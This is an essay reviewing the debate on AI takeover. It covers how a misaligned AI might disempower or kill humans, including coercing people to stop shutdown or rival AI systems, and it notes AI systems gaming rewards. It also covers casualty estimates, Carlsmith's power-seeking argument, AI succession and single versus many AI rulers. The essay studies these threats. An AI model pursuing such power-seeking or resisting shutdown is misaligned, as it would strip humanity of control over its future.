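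An AI might also control people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, and to direct their labour. Bales points out that these reasons would lead an AI to control humans only if its abilities fell within a certain range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI can't overpower humans, while an extremely strong one may gain little from their work and face little threat from them. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need its labour or be threatened by it. Or an AI might leave people alone once it no longer had reason to control them, in which case the disempowerment would not be permanent.

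Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us*, gives a reason to think the threat from humans would last longer. Even if humans couldn't harm a superintelligence themselves, they would have just shown that they can build one, and the next could be a serious rival. Soares concludes that killing everyone would probably be easier than preparing for whatever humans might build. That doesn't quite follow, since an AI might only need to keep people away from advanced computing. Bales compares this to how governments already restrict access to some dangerous technologies.

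Using force would also be risky for an AI, because humans would probably retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. An AI that was unsure of winning might do better to pay for human labour, much as nations often trade for what they could try to seize. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI companies consider training systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that under some conditions even a misaligned system would choose to cooperate rather than rebel. Trade could still lead to disempowerment, since a party that others depend on economically can use that dependence to control them, but this takes more steps than disempowerment by force.

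Finally, an AI could disempower people by reshaping the world for its own purposes, even if none of those purposes concerned people. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who plant trees or poison forests change the conditions of life for later generations. An AI could similarly alter the climate or the layout of cities in ways that made life harder for humans, or direct the whole of civilisation towards its own projects.

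### Why the strongest forms need broad goals

How far an AI would go along these routes depends on the scope of its goals. In Bales's example, a system that trades stocks has a narrow goal if it aims to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, and a broad goal if it aims to make money, with more always better and no limit on when or how.

An AI with a narrow goal needs few resources and soon has enough. It might coerce a few people who got in its way, but it would gain little from the trouble of seizing civilisation. An AI with a broad enough goal benefits from every extra resource, and even minor human interference hinders it, so it has reason to take whatever people need to live. It also has reason to control where civilisation is heading, since that determines how resources are used in the long run. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Why would AI aim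 to defeat humanity* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, where he argues that the danger comes from aims that are both unintended and ambitious.

However, if seizing control were very easy, a coalition of AI systems with narrow goals might do so and divide the gains. Many systems that each took a small share of resources could also leave people with too few.

Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broad goals. He considers the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most worried about takeover, are right in their assumptions. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leans towards scepticism. His doubts bear more on how likely a takeover is than on what would follow one. An AI with narrow goals would rarely have reason to seize the world, so an AI that had done so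 would probably have broad goals.

### Four border cases

A takeover may disempower people in some ways but not others, and it may or may not be permanent. Whether it counts as permanent depends on how likely people are to regain control, as with the regime that leaves a small chance of escape.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live comfortably but have no say | Yes, if an unused ability to control people is enough | No | Yes | Probably |
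| Humans keep Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy | Not if humans can defend Earth | No | Largely | Probably |
| Humans hand over control by consent and can take it back | No | No | Not while they can take it back | No |
| A few humans rule everyone else | Yes, for most people | Possibly, for most people | No | Only if nobody can remove the rulers |

People who live comfortably under an AI government keep the power to build good lives but lose their influence over civilisation. In Growiec and Prettner's "cornucopia", for example, people flourish but cannot interfere with the AI. They are disempowered if the word means disenfranchised, but not if it means incapacitated. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* argues that an AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes will keep it. If so, people's loss of control would last but their comfort might not,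 because they could not stop the AI from withdrawing it.

Bales considers a case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might allow this because they care a little about humans, or because humans have weapons that would survive a first strike and so deter an attack. People could then run a flourishing society on Earth but would have no say over nearly everything elsewhere. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from a judgement about how bad the arrangement is. It looks worse if people are morally required to put as many resources as possible to good use, and better if the AI civilisation is worth having. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of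 the influence, though Bales adds that this would not make it desirable to create them.

When humans hand over control by consent, the AI's position resembles the coach's. Humanity becomes disenfranchised when people lose the practical ability to take control back from an AI that resists. If switching the AI off would cut off the food supply, for example, people may have the right to do it but be unable to use that right. As in Greaves's secret lock-in, they may not notice the loss until much later. An agreement that was irrevocable from the start would disenfranchise humanity immediately and permanently, even if people entered it freely, and later generations would never have consented to it.

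If a few humans use AI to rule everyone else, nearly everyone loses power, but humanity as a species does not, because humans still shape civilisation. Bales calls this a form of disempowerment but sets it aside because he is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves. As with Matolcsi's treaty enforcers, humanity does count as disempowered if the rulers cannot overrule the AI systems that keep them in place, because the rulers have then lost control of the future too.

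### Whether an AI would leave survivors

The forum post's rule still applies to a takeover that some humans survive, though such a takeover is not extinction in the everyday sense. How close the outcome comes to the galaxy case depends on the size of the survivors' share.

Soares argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to humans would kill them as a side effect of its projects. The Sun has far more useful energy than living things do, but that doesn't protect people, because the AI can use both, and Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. AISafety.info adds that an advanced AI civilisation might change the atmosphere or use the Earth's surface for building materials.

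Trade is one reason to expect better treatment. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that the principle doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. There are far fewer horses now than before the car, for example. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take humans apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

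Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed case for expecting survivors in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that everyone would die if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive. But he thinks a very small motive could be enough to protect people from the side effects of industrial growth, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. The main loss would be a delay, probably of less than a month, while the AI moved people into shelters or avoided boiling the oceans. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

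The motive might come from the AI's own preferences, if training left it with some slight concern for people. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024), which collects earlier exchanges on the subject, includes the argument that there is almost no selection pressure against small amounts of kindness. The motive might also come from trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens the AI expects to meet. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.

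He puts the probability of at least a small motive at about 85%. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, several AIs are racing each other, or the AI never acts on something so minor. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. Allowing for stronger motives too, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction.

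A small motive would do little to prevent deaths from other causes. An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, and Greenblatt estimates about a 5% chance that this would cause extinction if industrial growth does not. He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. In total, he estimates about a 25% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so overall expected deaths are around half of everyone alive.

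Yudkowsky had already attacked the argument that an AI would spare Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Asking an AI to spare that much would be like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. However small the share, an AI would leave it to Earth only if it had some reason to want to.

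The debate in the comments on Greenblatt's post was mainly about what it means to want something slightly. Suppose an AI values a star at 1,000 if it uses the star itself and at 10 if it gives the star to humans. It does best by its own standards if it keeps every star, so humans get nothing rather than a 1% share. One commenter compared this to a shopper who likes apples a little and peaches much more, and so never buys an apple.

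The result changes if the AI also objects to killing. Another commenter supposed that it counts each human death as a loss of 1. Killing eight billion people would then be a loss of 8 billion, and the AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid it. But a galaxy like ours contains about a hundred billion stars, so the AI would kill everyone if sparing humanity meant a delay that put even one such galaxy out of reach. Greenblatt replied that he has in mind an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on people however much it had. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and notes that even fairly utilitarian humans probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answered that this may be true of humans, but that humans are a poor guide to AI systems produced by reinforcement learning.

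This seems to be the main crux, and nobody has evidence that settles it. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic during the exchange. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend even one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that people would welcome the form an AI's slight concern for them would take. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes an AI that preserves humans but edits them to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove painful parasites from nature. Another AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. In a response to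 Greenblatt that a reader copied into the same comment thread, Soares wrote that humans would at best end up as something like zoo animals. Greenblatt doesn't dispute that survivors would be disempowered, and he counts changing people drastically without their consent as killing them. He and Soares still disagree about how likely an AI would be to prefer leaving people as they are.

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*) that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity. He argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or be exterminated. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share. Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that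 it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation.

That 89% is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. It is consistent with Levin's other figures only if "takeover" means the 37% of futures in which more than 1% of people die. Greenblatt also counts takeovers in which AI systems seize effectively all power but kill almost nobody, and these lower his average.

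## Whether an AI-run future could be good enough not to count

An AI takeover could lead to a civilisation with far more happy beings than Earth has ever had. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that such a future need not be a catastrophe, even if none of those beings were human. If they are right, a rule that counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe will sometimes be wrong.

### From disempowerment to catastrophe

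The case for calling AI rule a catastrophe usually rests on four claims:

- AI systems, and not humans, set the course of the future.
- Nobody chose the AI systems' goals for the value they would produce.
- Most goals, when something powerful pursues them without limit, realize little of what matters.
- Nobody can put things right later.

Together these imply that the future permanently loses most of its value, which would make a takeover an existential catastrophe under both Greaves's test and the forum post's rule.

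AI systems set the course of an AI-run future by definition, but critics can dispute the other claims. People who favour a deliberate handover to well-designed AI expect humans to choose its goals with care. Those who think intelligent minds converge on good aims, or that machine minds will be happy by default, deny that most goals would produce little of value. An AI civilisation might also revise its values and correct its own mistakes, in which case the loss of value could be temporary even if humans never regained control.

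Joe Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), makes the step from disempowerment to catastrophe an explicit premise, the last of six. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

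Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave their own probabilities. The labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), which criticises the argument.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
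| **Possibility:** it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| **Alignment Difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| **Power-Seeking:** some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
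| **Disempowerment:** this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| **Catastrophe:** this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises exactly. He warns against taking the number too seriously. His low and high estimates for the premises give results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but his note in the report doesn't give new figures for each premise, so it is unclear whether his view of the last premise changed.

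The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, though their figures for the six premises multiply to only about 0.2%. Carlsmith reported that their written arguments hadn't changed his views much. Both sets of figures are several years old, and most forecasters would probably rate Possibility higher today. Progress in AI matters much less for Catastrophe, which is mainly a judgement about value.

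That judgement makes little difference to Carlsmith's total. Without the last premise, his figures give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, and including it lowers the total to 5.1%. With the superforecasters' 40% for that premise, the total would fall to 2.2%.

### Carlsmith's reasons for 95%

Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise. He loosely follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, so whether disempowerment counts as one depends on how good a future the AI systems would try to create.

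Carlsmith considers the possibility that all or most intelligent minds will end up with similar goals. One suggested reason is that some goals are objectively right, and a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise this and act on it. He finds this unconvincing. If programmers build an AI that tries to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will only make it better at losing. It won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned exactly what people mean by "good".

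Carlsmith finds it harder to assess whether the benefits of cooperation might lead intelligent agents to converge on it. Those benefits depend on the balance of power, and an AI much stronger than humans may gain little from treating them well. He adds that the history of atrocities by intelligent, strategic humans is not comforting.

Other grounds for optimism are that the AI systems that disempowered humans might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want, or share some human values. Carlsmith mentions these possibilities but doesn't examine them, so his 95% includes an undefended judgement that they probably aren't enough. Defenders of AI successors rely heavily on these possibilities.

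Carlsmith also limits the premise to disempowerment that humans did not intend. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may be the right path, but he wants humanity to choose it "on purpose". He does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build, and he allows that some of those systems might have legitimate claims to political rights. He worries that humans could lose control before they are mature enough to understand the options and choose well.

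Several reviewers of the report were less confident. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last premise a 50% probability because he thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly misaligned and might even be better than human values. Christian Tarsney gave it 80%. He thought it plausible that, in some of these scenarios, humans ought to have given the systems power but hadn't.

David Thorstad, by contrast, gave the premise 98%, although he put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 0.00002%. He was among the reviewers most sceptical that a takeover would happen and most confident that it would be a disaster. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will take over without doubting that a takeover would be bad.

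### Fewer takeovers or better ones

In a 2026 paper, Thorstad attacks the reasoning behind Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that many kinds of agent will seek it. Thorstad argues that this isn't enough to establish that AI systems would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

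An AI can be misaligned without threatening humans, for example if it valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to threaten humans. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

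He argues that no known training failure comes close to either kind, and that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave the right moral reasons. This is only weak evidence about how such a system would behave if it had real power. Carlsmith's chess player could also explain what people mean by "good" without caring about it, and Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break rules to get reward.

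If Thorstad is right, takeovers are less likely, but any that happen would be no better. An AI willing to disempower everyone would have to be one of the badly misaligned systems he considers unlikely. If it gave human freedom almost no weight, there would be little reason to expect it to care about other beings. Swamping is harder to judge because the result depends on what the AI valued more than human freedom. The future would be worth very little if that was the number of paperclips in the universe, but an impartial observer might think the AI had made the right choice if it was the welfare of trillions of new minds.

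### The impartial case for AI successors

Thorstad lists three reasons someone might deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. First, some philosophers hold that creating happy people who would otherwise not exist doesn't make the world better. Second, some worry that humanity's descendants would suffer. Third, the beings that replaced humans might be wiser and more numerous. The first two reasons apply equally to an asteroid impact that leaves the planet empty, so only the third is a reason to treat AI differently.

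Those who argue that an AI-run future could be good enough not to count as an existential catastrophe start from impartiality. On this basis, Greaves allows that even a non-sentient AI could replace humanity without catastrophe, provided it created enough beings with good lives.

Estimates of how large the future could be also seem to favour this view. Bostrom calculates that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. The reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most minds run on computers. Anyone who judges futures only by total welfare must therefore expect the best ones to consist almost entirely of digital minds, whoever is in charge. They would then have reason to favour human control only if humans would create more of these minds or give them better lives.

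It isn't obvious that an AI-run future would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Most people show little interest in filling the universe with happy minds, and AI systems might be more inclined to do so. Uncertainty about whether machines can be conscious may not make a takeover an existential catastrophe either. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 100, and that an AI-run future would be equally good if its inhabitants were conscious and worth nothing if they weren't. With a 70% chance of consciousness, the AI-run future has an expected value of 70. A takeover would then destroy at most 30% of the expected value, which is not an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's suggested thresholds. The inhabitants might also be more conscious than humans, or need fewer resources for each good life.

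But Bostrom's estimates also make it harder for an AI-run future to be good enough. Suppose humans would have realized just one millionth of the digital potential, or 10⁴⁸ years of good life. An AI that created 10³⁴ years of equally good life would have made a civilisation vastly larger than any in history, but realized only one part in a hundred trillion of what humans would have achieved. If human control had otherwise been likely, the AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test.

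### Choosing a successor

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He noted that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He did not think that just any AI would make a good successor, and his best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy at the time was which AIs would.

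Christiano considered a deliberately implausible plan in which researchers simulate Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces intelligent life and a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. The researchers then show its inhabitants the real world and hand over control. Because the simulated people run on computers, they can think much faster than humans and survive an ecological disaster. They could also more easily align any AI they build later, since its speed advantage over them would be smaller.

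Before handing over control, the researchers would test whether the simulated people were "nice", meaning that they would also hand control to another civilisation rather than run a high risk of extinction. Part of the policy's appeal is the golden rule. If many civilisations followed such a policy, one that failed to align its own AI could pass control to another that might succeed. The policy needs to be selective, because a civilisation that would hand control to anyone is no better a choice than one picked at random.

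In the discussion, one critic objected that humans know very little about how alien societies develop, so predicting what such a society would do with real power might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thought the researchers could learn a lot by running the simulation under many different conditions.

The plan depends on choosing a successor carefully, so it is little reason to favour whichever AI happens to win a struggle for power. Christiano strongly preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor. With aligned AI, people keep their options open and have longer to think before doing anything irreversible.

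Forethought makes a more ambitious argument for handing decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on philosophy. People have a reason to bring about now whatever they would be motivated to bring about if they were wiser and more reflective. If the AI systems discover objective values that conflict with what people currently want, Forethought says that on most views we should pursue the objective values. If there are no objective values, no such conflict can arise, and the AI systems will develop an improved version of human values rather than something alien.

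This reasoning can be disputed at several points. Someone may accept that a wiser version of themselves would want something without agreeing that this gives them a reason to give up control now. It is also unclear why philosophical reflection would lead an AI to improved human values unless it started from human values. Carlsmith's chess player, for example, could reflect for centuries and still want to lose. Forethought recognises that a handover raises questions about whether the AI would be aligned and ethically reflective enough, and a misaligned AI that seized power would have met neither condition.

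Humanity could choose its successor deliberately and still get a bad result. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on one, it might look ideal at the time but turn out to be dismally flawed. A voluntary handover could therefore be an existential catastrophe by the value test.

### Why an AI-run future might be worth little

Critics of AI succession need not prefer humans simply for being human. Nate Soares has said he would consider it a win if the future were full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks AI systems with the wrong goals would make the future bleak, without fun of any kind.

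Bostrom calls one version of this outcome unconsummated realization, in which a civilisation develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. His future of wealthy machines without consciousness is the extreme case. In milder cases, there might be far fewer conscious beings than the resources could support, or enormous numbers of them with much less happiness than they could have had. They might also be very happy but lack something else that a really good future needs.

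The last possibility leads to the argument, closely associated with Yudkowsky, that value is fragile. He argues that what people care about has many parts, and that losing even one could ruin the whole. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might work out which single experience was best and repeat it forever.

The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and an AI gets nine completely right but leaves out the tenth. The future keeps 90% of its value if that value is the average of the parts, but it is worth nothing if the parts are multiplied, because the missing one counts as zero. Aschenbrenner's subtly misaligned AI would do little damage in the first case and could do enormous damage in the second.

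Nobody has shown that the value of a future comes from multiplying separate factors together. For a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, endless repetition of the best experience might be close to ideal. Fragility is most plausible for people who value many things, such as knowledge, friendship and variety, and who think that more of one cannot make up for the absence of another. The argument from fragility is also stronger against random goals than against the goals of AI systems that have learned from human writing, though those systems may not care about what they read.

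Even a hedonist has reason to question whether an AI with unrelated goals would create happy minds. Greaves shows that an unfeeling AI could do so, but not that it is likely to. Christiano argued that if we wouldn't be happy for an AI to get what it wants, we shouldn't count on its goals producing something valuable by accident. If an AI builds as many of some object as it can, and the objects happen to be conscious and enjoy existing, that is better than nothing. But the total value will probably be far below what the same resources could have achieved, because nobody is trying to make the objects' lives good.

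This argument compares the AI with someone who does try to make lives good. The gap between AI and human control would be smaller if humans would have spent nearly all the resources on status and consumption. People who expect a lot from human control generally assume that humans with plenty of time and wealth would reflect on their values and become more altruistic, but it is hard to know whether they would.

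An AI-run future could also be worse than extinction. Pain evolved in animals because it helps guide their behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that felt pain if this was an efficient way to control them. If there were enough of these workers, their suffering could outweigh everything good in the AI's civilisation. The AI might also spread through space and displace alien life that would otherwise have flourished.

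### What humanity would lose even in a happy world

People in this debate have so far assumed that an AI-run future is good if its inhabitants have good lives. Many people would object to a takeover even if they were sure the inhabitants would be happy.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, the growth of knowledge, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Continuity matters to this project, just as it does to an individual life. Someone who cares about how their life goes wouldn't normally agree to die so that a happier stranger could take their place. Adams thinks that people owe the human project some loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet who understood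 it would owe it respect.

On this view, a takeover that killed everyone and started an unrelated civilisation would end the project, however well the newcomers lived. The case is less clear for AI systems that cared about human history and carried on human science and art. They might continue the project much as grandchildren do, but it would be hard to call them loyal to it if they had killed the people working on it.

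Some simpler objections do not depend on whether the AI later builds a better world. Nearly everyone alive would strongly prefer not to lose control of the future, and an AI that took control by force would override that preference. People who believe that important decisions should come from informed democratic debate can object that no such debate took place. Bostrom argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

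A takeover would wrong people, but that alone doesn't make it an existential catastrophe. A conqueror can act unjustly and still leave behind a flourishing country. Greaves's definition also requires a loss comparable to premature extinction, though a footnote allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count in principle. Someone who agrees with Adams might see the end of the human project as such a loss. But if only welfare matters, the injustice of a takeover adds almost nothing to the total once the future is large enough.

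### Counting by rule or by value

The alternative to the forum post's rule is to judge each takeover by the value of the future it leads to. How often the rule misclassifies a takeover depends on how likely a good outcome is. With Carlsmith's 95%, it would wrongly count about one permanent, unintended takeover in 20 as a catastrophe. With the superforecasters' 40%, it would be wrong about three times in five. The rule also gives the same label to a takeover that leads to a universe of happy, curious minds and one that leads to endless suffering. People who can't prevent a takeover may still be able to influence what kind of AI carries it out, and the rule gives them no reason to care which kind.

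Judging each case by its value avoids these problems, but forecasters with different ethics would classify the same worlds differently. They also couldn't check their answers. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use, so the first few centuries of AI rule would reveal almost nothing about the future's total value. Forecasters who expected humans to waste the future would also find it easier to excuse an AI for taking it from them. And if value means only welfare, an AI could kill eight billion people without causing an existential catastrophe, provided it created enough happy replacements.

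Carlsmith's report avoids this choice by treating disempowerment and catastrophe as separate premises. Readers can accept his 5.4% for permanent disempowerment and use their own ethical views to judge whether that would be a catastrophe. A forecast that gives a single number for "existential catastrophe" doesn't let readers separate the two questions. If it uses the forum post's rule, the number is the probability that humanity is destroyed or disempowered, and readers have to decide for themselves how much value would be lost.

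## Whether it matters if one AI or many hold power

The forum post's rule gives the same label to a disempowered humanity whether one AI rules it or a thousand do. Greaves's test depends on the value of the future, so it may give different results for the two cases. A single AI has no rivals to fight, but also nobody to stop it. Several AIs with different goals may include some that care about people, but they could waste much of the future competing with each other.

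### One set of goals

Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls rule by one AI "AI monotheism" and rule by many "AI polytheism". Under a single AI, everything depends on the goals it has when it takes control. Even wealth and property exist only as long as the AI allows them.

According to the essay, people would have to align a single ruling AI on the first attempt, but with many AIs they could learn from early mistakes. For example, researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had needed a method that worked the first time on GPT-4, but developers later used trial and error to find methods that worked reasonably well. This advantage mostly disappears once humans no longer rule, so it is a reason to avoid one dominant system while people are still building AI, but not much of a reason to expect rule by many AIs to go well.

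Even after an AI takeover, a single ruler is a problem because nothing can check it. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge describes a singleton as a fixed point, because a world ruled by one will stay that way. Several AIs could join forces against a member that harmed the rest, but nobody could do this to a singleton, however strange its goals.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post mostly about worlds where humans still take part, lists further dangers of concentrated power. Some, such as ruthless people fighting their way to the top of an organisation, wouldn't apply to an AI whose copies all share its goals. But bad values could still become permanent, and a single hidden flaw could still affect everything. The post also notes that concentrated power has historically accompanied totalitarianism, though this pattern comes from human governments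 and may be only weak evidence about AI.

A single ruler also has advantages. It doesn't need to use resources to defend itself against rivals, and if its goals happen to be good, no rival can stop it from achieving them.

### War, competition and the race for space

The main danger of having many rulers is what Bostrom calls ephemeral realization, one of his two kinds of flawed realization. In this outcome, a civilisation develops mature technology and uses it well at first, but something in the arrangement dooms it to decline. For example, it might split into factions that nobody can reunite, because the last chance to form a singleton was while the technology was developing.

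Bostrom describes three ways in which such factions could ruin the future. They could go to war, although he doubts a war would last forever, since a treaty or conquest would probably end it. Large numbers of machine intelligences could compete, economically and by natural selection, and gradually lose whatever was good about them. Or the factions could race to colonise space, with self-copying machines using up resources to get ahead of each other. He credits the last two ideas to papers Robin Hanson wrote in the 1990s.

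Strictly speaking, a future must be good at first to count as an ephemeral realization. So the idea applies best to a world where some of the ruling AIs mean well, and it explains why their good intentions may not be enough.

Hanson's book *Age of Em* is one of the earliest studies of a world with huge numbers of competing digital minds. Its minds are emulations, software copies of human minds that would presumably start with human feelings and concerns. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* treats artificial minds as more likely than emulations, and suggests that they might copy themselves until the available energy could support no more of them. An AI that spent some of its resources on people would then grow more slowly than one that spent everything on expansion.

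Small differences in growth rates compound. Suppose AIs that care about people start with 10% of all resources. In each period they give 5% of what they have to humans and double the rest, while their rivals double everything. After 50 periods, the caring AIs hold less than 1% of the total.

A caring AI could foresee this and put off most of its generosity until the competition ended. Bostrom argues that a civilisation's total value depends mainly on how well it uses resources in the distant future, so the AI might lose little by waiting. It would still have to keep people alive in the meantime, but on Greenblatt's estimates that would take few resources. Waiting gives less protection against changes in the AI's own values. The essay points out that AIs will keep learning from each other, and that even random changes in their opinions would nearly always take them further from human values.

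The race to settle space could also determine how many AIs hold substantial power. The essay argues that war over long distances in space mostly favours defenders, so an AI that had settled a distant region would be very hard to remove. An AI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could therefore gain nearly all of the reachable universe, even if those rivals survived on Earth. But it might have to keep stopping them for thousands or even millions of years, because settlers need that long to become secure in a distant galaxy.

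In his keynote, Millidge questions whether fierce competition destroys everything of value. Plankton compete extremely fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single species has taken over. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it. Humans also evolved under this sort of competition, and Millidge thinks that affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved largely because they help animals explore or cooperate. Competing AIs might develop something similar if they have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.

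Commenters on the keynote doubted that people would benefit. One accepted that machines might develop trust and coalitions, but saw no good reason to expect these to include humans, or even machines with feelings. The commenter wrote that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world with only companies in it would be dead. Another argued that human habits of cooperation are easy to exploit, and that people would die out before the interesting cooperation began. Millidge's own conditions support these doubts, because one of them is equal power, which humans would not have after a takeover.

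### A one-in-ten chance of alignment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two kinds of AI rule with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one superintelligent AI defeated all others and ruled alone, there would be a 10% chance that it was aligned. If a large population of superintelligent AIs ruled instead, it is nearly certain that about a tenth of them would be aligned.

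Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would probably do better with many AI rulers, because the tenth of AIs that were aligned would advocate for it. But even if many of the AIs were aligned, people could die in long and pointless wars between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single AI.

The population has to be fairly large for this to work. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is only 19% with two AIs, but 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty.

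Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not estimate how much value an aligned tenth would preserve, so the calculation below extends their example. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and is still worth 100 if every ruler is aligned but 0 if none is. If value is proportional to the aligned share, rule by a single AI gives a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 0, while rule by many AIs gives 10 for certain. Both have an expected value of 10.

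At α = 50%, a takeover is an existential catastrophe if it leaves a future worth less than 50. Rule by a single AI then has a 90% probability of being a catastrophe, and rule by many AIs is certain to be one. The ranking changes if an aligned tenth can protect humans and so preserve most of the future's value, for example 60 in the table.

| What an aligned tenth of the rulers can secure | Rule by one AI | Rule by many AIs |
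|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the value | Expected value 10; catastrophe with 90% probability | Value 10; certain catastrophe |
| Protection for humans, worth 60 | Expected value 10; catastrophe with 90% probability | Value 60; no catastrophe |
| Nothing, because the other rulers overrule them | Expected value 10; catastrophe with 90% probability | Value 0; certain catastrophe |

The 90% in the table comes from counting "an aligned AI takes over" and "a misaligned AI takes over" as separate events. If the event is instead "one AI takes over", and nobody knows its goals, the future has an expected value of 10 and the takeover is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test.

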